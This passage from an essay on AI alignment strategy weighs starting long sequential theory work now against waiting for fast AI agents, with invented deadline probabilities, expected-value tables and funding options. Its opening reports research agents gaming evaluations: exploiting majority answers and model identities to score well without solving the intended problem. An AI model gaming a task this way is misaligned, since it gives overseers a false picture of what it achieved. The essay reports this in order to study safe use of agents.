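But people can't put off the experiments until agents are cheap, because early experiments show how to use agents safely. In the math problems that Wen and colleagues prepared, their agents found that the most common answer to a question was usually correct. An agent could use this to score well without solving the problem the researchers cared about, which was how to learn from a weak teacher. On the programming problems, the agents identified which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right.

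The researchers also considered limiting how often agents could submit results, but this suppressed cheating only at extreme limits, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Someone who had waited for cheap agents would still have had to learn all this, but with less time.

The second premise is also uncertain. In mathematics this year, AI has completed some long chains of reasoning in hours, once somebody had stated the problem. If AI can soon do conceptual work too, people who spend the next three years on such work may finish only what AI could have done in a few months.

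Partial automation would help much less with a chain of tasks than with separate ones. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR that when AI succeeds on a set of tasks half the time on average, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. If an alignment project consisted of 300 separate tasks like these, agents that could retry would finish about 200 and leave 100 for people. If it were a chain of eight such tasks, agents would have a (2/3)⁸, or about 4%, chance of finishing it without help. On average, people would have to do two or three of the steps, and the agents would have to wait for them.

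Cotton-Barratt recommends tracking the automation of empirical and conceptual research separately, partly because a subtly misaligned system could do different amounts of damage in each. Even if AI becomes able to do conceptual work in time, people may not be ready to rely on it.

### An example with three deadlines

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that dangerous AI will arrive in three years, a 30% chance that it will arrive in ten, and a 20% chance that it will arrive in 25. There is also a 50% chance that aligning it requires a chain of research that would take people eight years. A team can start this research now or in three years, when AI may be able to do it ten times as fast.

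| Deadline | Chance | Start now, end in year 8 | Start in year 3, end in year 11 | AI starts in year 3, ends in year 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.5 | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| 10 years | 0.3 | In time | Too late | In time |
| 25 years | 0.2 | In time | In time | In time |
| Chance that the chain is both necessary and in time | | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

If people have to do the whole chain, waiting three years reduces its chance of being useful from 0.25 to 0.10, but waiting does not reduce that chance if AI can do the work ten times as fast from year three.

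AI would not have to do all of the work. Suppose people must do some of the eight years' work and AI does the rest at ten times their speed. A project that starts in year three still meets the ten-year deadline if people have to do no more than about 6.9 of the eight years' work.

The entire loss from waiting comes from the ten-year deadline, because the chain would miss a three-year deadline and meet a 25-year one whether it started now or in 2029. A three-year delay to an eight-year chain matters only if the deadline falls between year eight and year 11. Full AGI would probably arrive before then on Legg's dates and after then on the panel's. So people who are sure that either forecast is right have little reason to start this chain now rather than in 2029, but people who are unsure when AGI will arrive have more.

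A longer chain changes this. If work on Soares's 25-year pieces started today, it would end in 2051, close to the panel's median, and each year of delay would make it less likely to finish in time. Anyone who accepts both his figure and the panel's dates has a strong reason to start now.

In the example, an eight-year chain that starts two years in still meets the ten-year deadline, so the field could first spend up to two years on experiments to find out whether alignment needs the chain. If it didn't, the team would save eight years of work. Real deadlines don't leave such a convenient margin, so even a short delay carries some risk.

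Waiting three years might also help the team choose a better chain, because it would know more by then. If Ord's tenfold loss from nearsightedness builds up evenly over 25 years, it comes to a factor of about 1.3 every three years. Starting now would still be better, because it makes the chain 2.5 times as likely to be both necessary and in time. But AI is changing so quickly that researchers may learn more in the next three years than Ord's figures imply.

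### When each choice wins

Suppose a single team must either start the chain immediately or do three years of experiments first. Let g be the good that the finished chain does if alignment needs it, and h the good that the experiments do if alignment doesn't need it. Suppose also, which favors theory, that the experiments do no good if alignment needs the chain.

Starting the chain now is worth 0.25g on average. Doing experiments first is worth 0.5h + 0.10g if people do the chain afterwards, and 0.5h + 0.25g if fast AI does it. If a is the chance that AI will be able to do it, the team should start the chain first only when:

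0.15 × (1 − a) × g > 0.5 × h

| Chance that AI can do the chain from year 3 | How many times as much good the chain must do as the experiments |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 6.7 |
| 80% | 17 |
| 95% | 67 |

Even the higher ratios are possible when hardly anybody is working on the chain. More than 500 people adjust the behaviour of existing models, so five more would increase their number by less than 1%. If nobody is working on a particular chain, five people might be the only ones to attempt it. A second team of five on the same chain would be worth much less.

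The threshold also depends on how likely each deadline is. If the chance of a three-year deadline rises to 0.8 and the other chances shrink in proportion, the first figure in the table rises from 3.3 to 8.3. If instead the ten-year deadline has a chance of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, that figure falls to 1.7.

The example's most doubtful assumption is that the deadline and the arrival of helpful AI are separate events. An AI system that can do eight years of conceptual research in ten months may be the dangerous system itself, or may arrive shortly before it. The time between the two arrivals then matters most.

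If fast AI always arrives a year before the deadline, it can finish the chain even when the deadline is only three years away, which no human team could do. A head start by people would shorten the gap AI needs between its arrival and the deadline. With a three-year deadline, AI that starts from nothing needs almost ten months. If people start today and have done two of the eight years' work when fast AI arrives, and AI can pick up exactly where they stopped, it needs just over seven months. Nesov's argument therefore matters most if the gap turns out to be between about seven and ten months and half-finished theory is easy to pass on.

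### What a funder could do

A funder can support a few people for many years. Five theorists at $150,000 a year would cost $6 million over eight years, less than 2% of what a funder with $40 million a year would spend in that time. The funder would have to accept years without a publication, but could reconsider the grant every two years, based on whether alignment still seems to need sequential research and whether AI can now do it faster.

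Funding a person instead of a fixed project would also make nearsightedness less harmful. Ord counts training among the things worth investing in early, and a theorist who has spent four years on a definition that turned out not to matter can apply that training to another problem. Forethought similarly warns that something would be lost if people put off all the work that is useful only on long timelines.

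A funder could also pay for many independent attempts, which in the example is the only way people can meet the three-year deadline by themselves. Suppose each team has a 5% chance of finding a shortcut that takes less than three years, and otherwise needs the full eight. One team's chance of producing a necessary result in time rises from 0.25 to about 0.26. With ten teams, the chance that at least one finds a shortcut is 40%, and the total rises to 0.35. The nine extra teams together add about a third as much as the first team did, at nine times the cost. They add even less if they all start from the same ideas, so the funder should choose people who disagree about where to begin.

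A funder could also pay people to turn vague questions into clearly stated problems, including by designing the evaluations that Wen and colleagues expect to become the main bottleneck. frmsaul wants the safety community to build more benchmarks for its own research, and notes that benchmarks already exist for AI systems that improve AI. In theoretical research, the equivalent would be a definition others can test, or a conjecture that mathematicians and AI systems can try to prove.

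This choice does reasonably well under every deadline in the example. If only three years remain, AI agents will need good problems to work on as soon as they can solve them. If 25 years remain, the same problems can attract specialists from other fields. The main danger is that people will state problems that are precise but irrelevant, as MIRI sometimes did. A funder could reduce this danger by asking applicants to explain what alignment researchers would do differently if they had the answer.

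Long sequential projects need so few people that a large funder can pay for them and still spend most of its budget on experiments. Individual researchers have a harder choice, because someone who could lead a team of agents or spend eight years on a theory can't do both. The better choice may depend mostly on whether anyone else would take up the theory.
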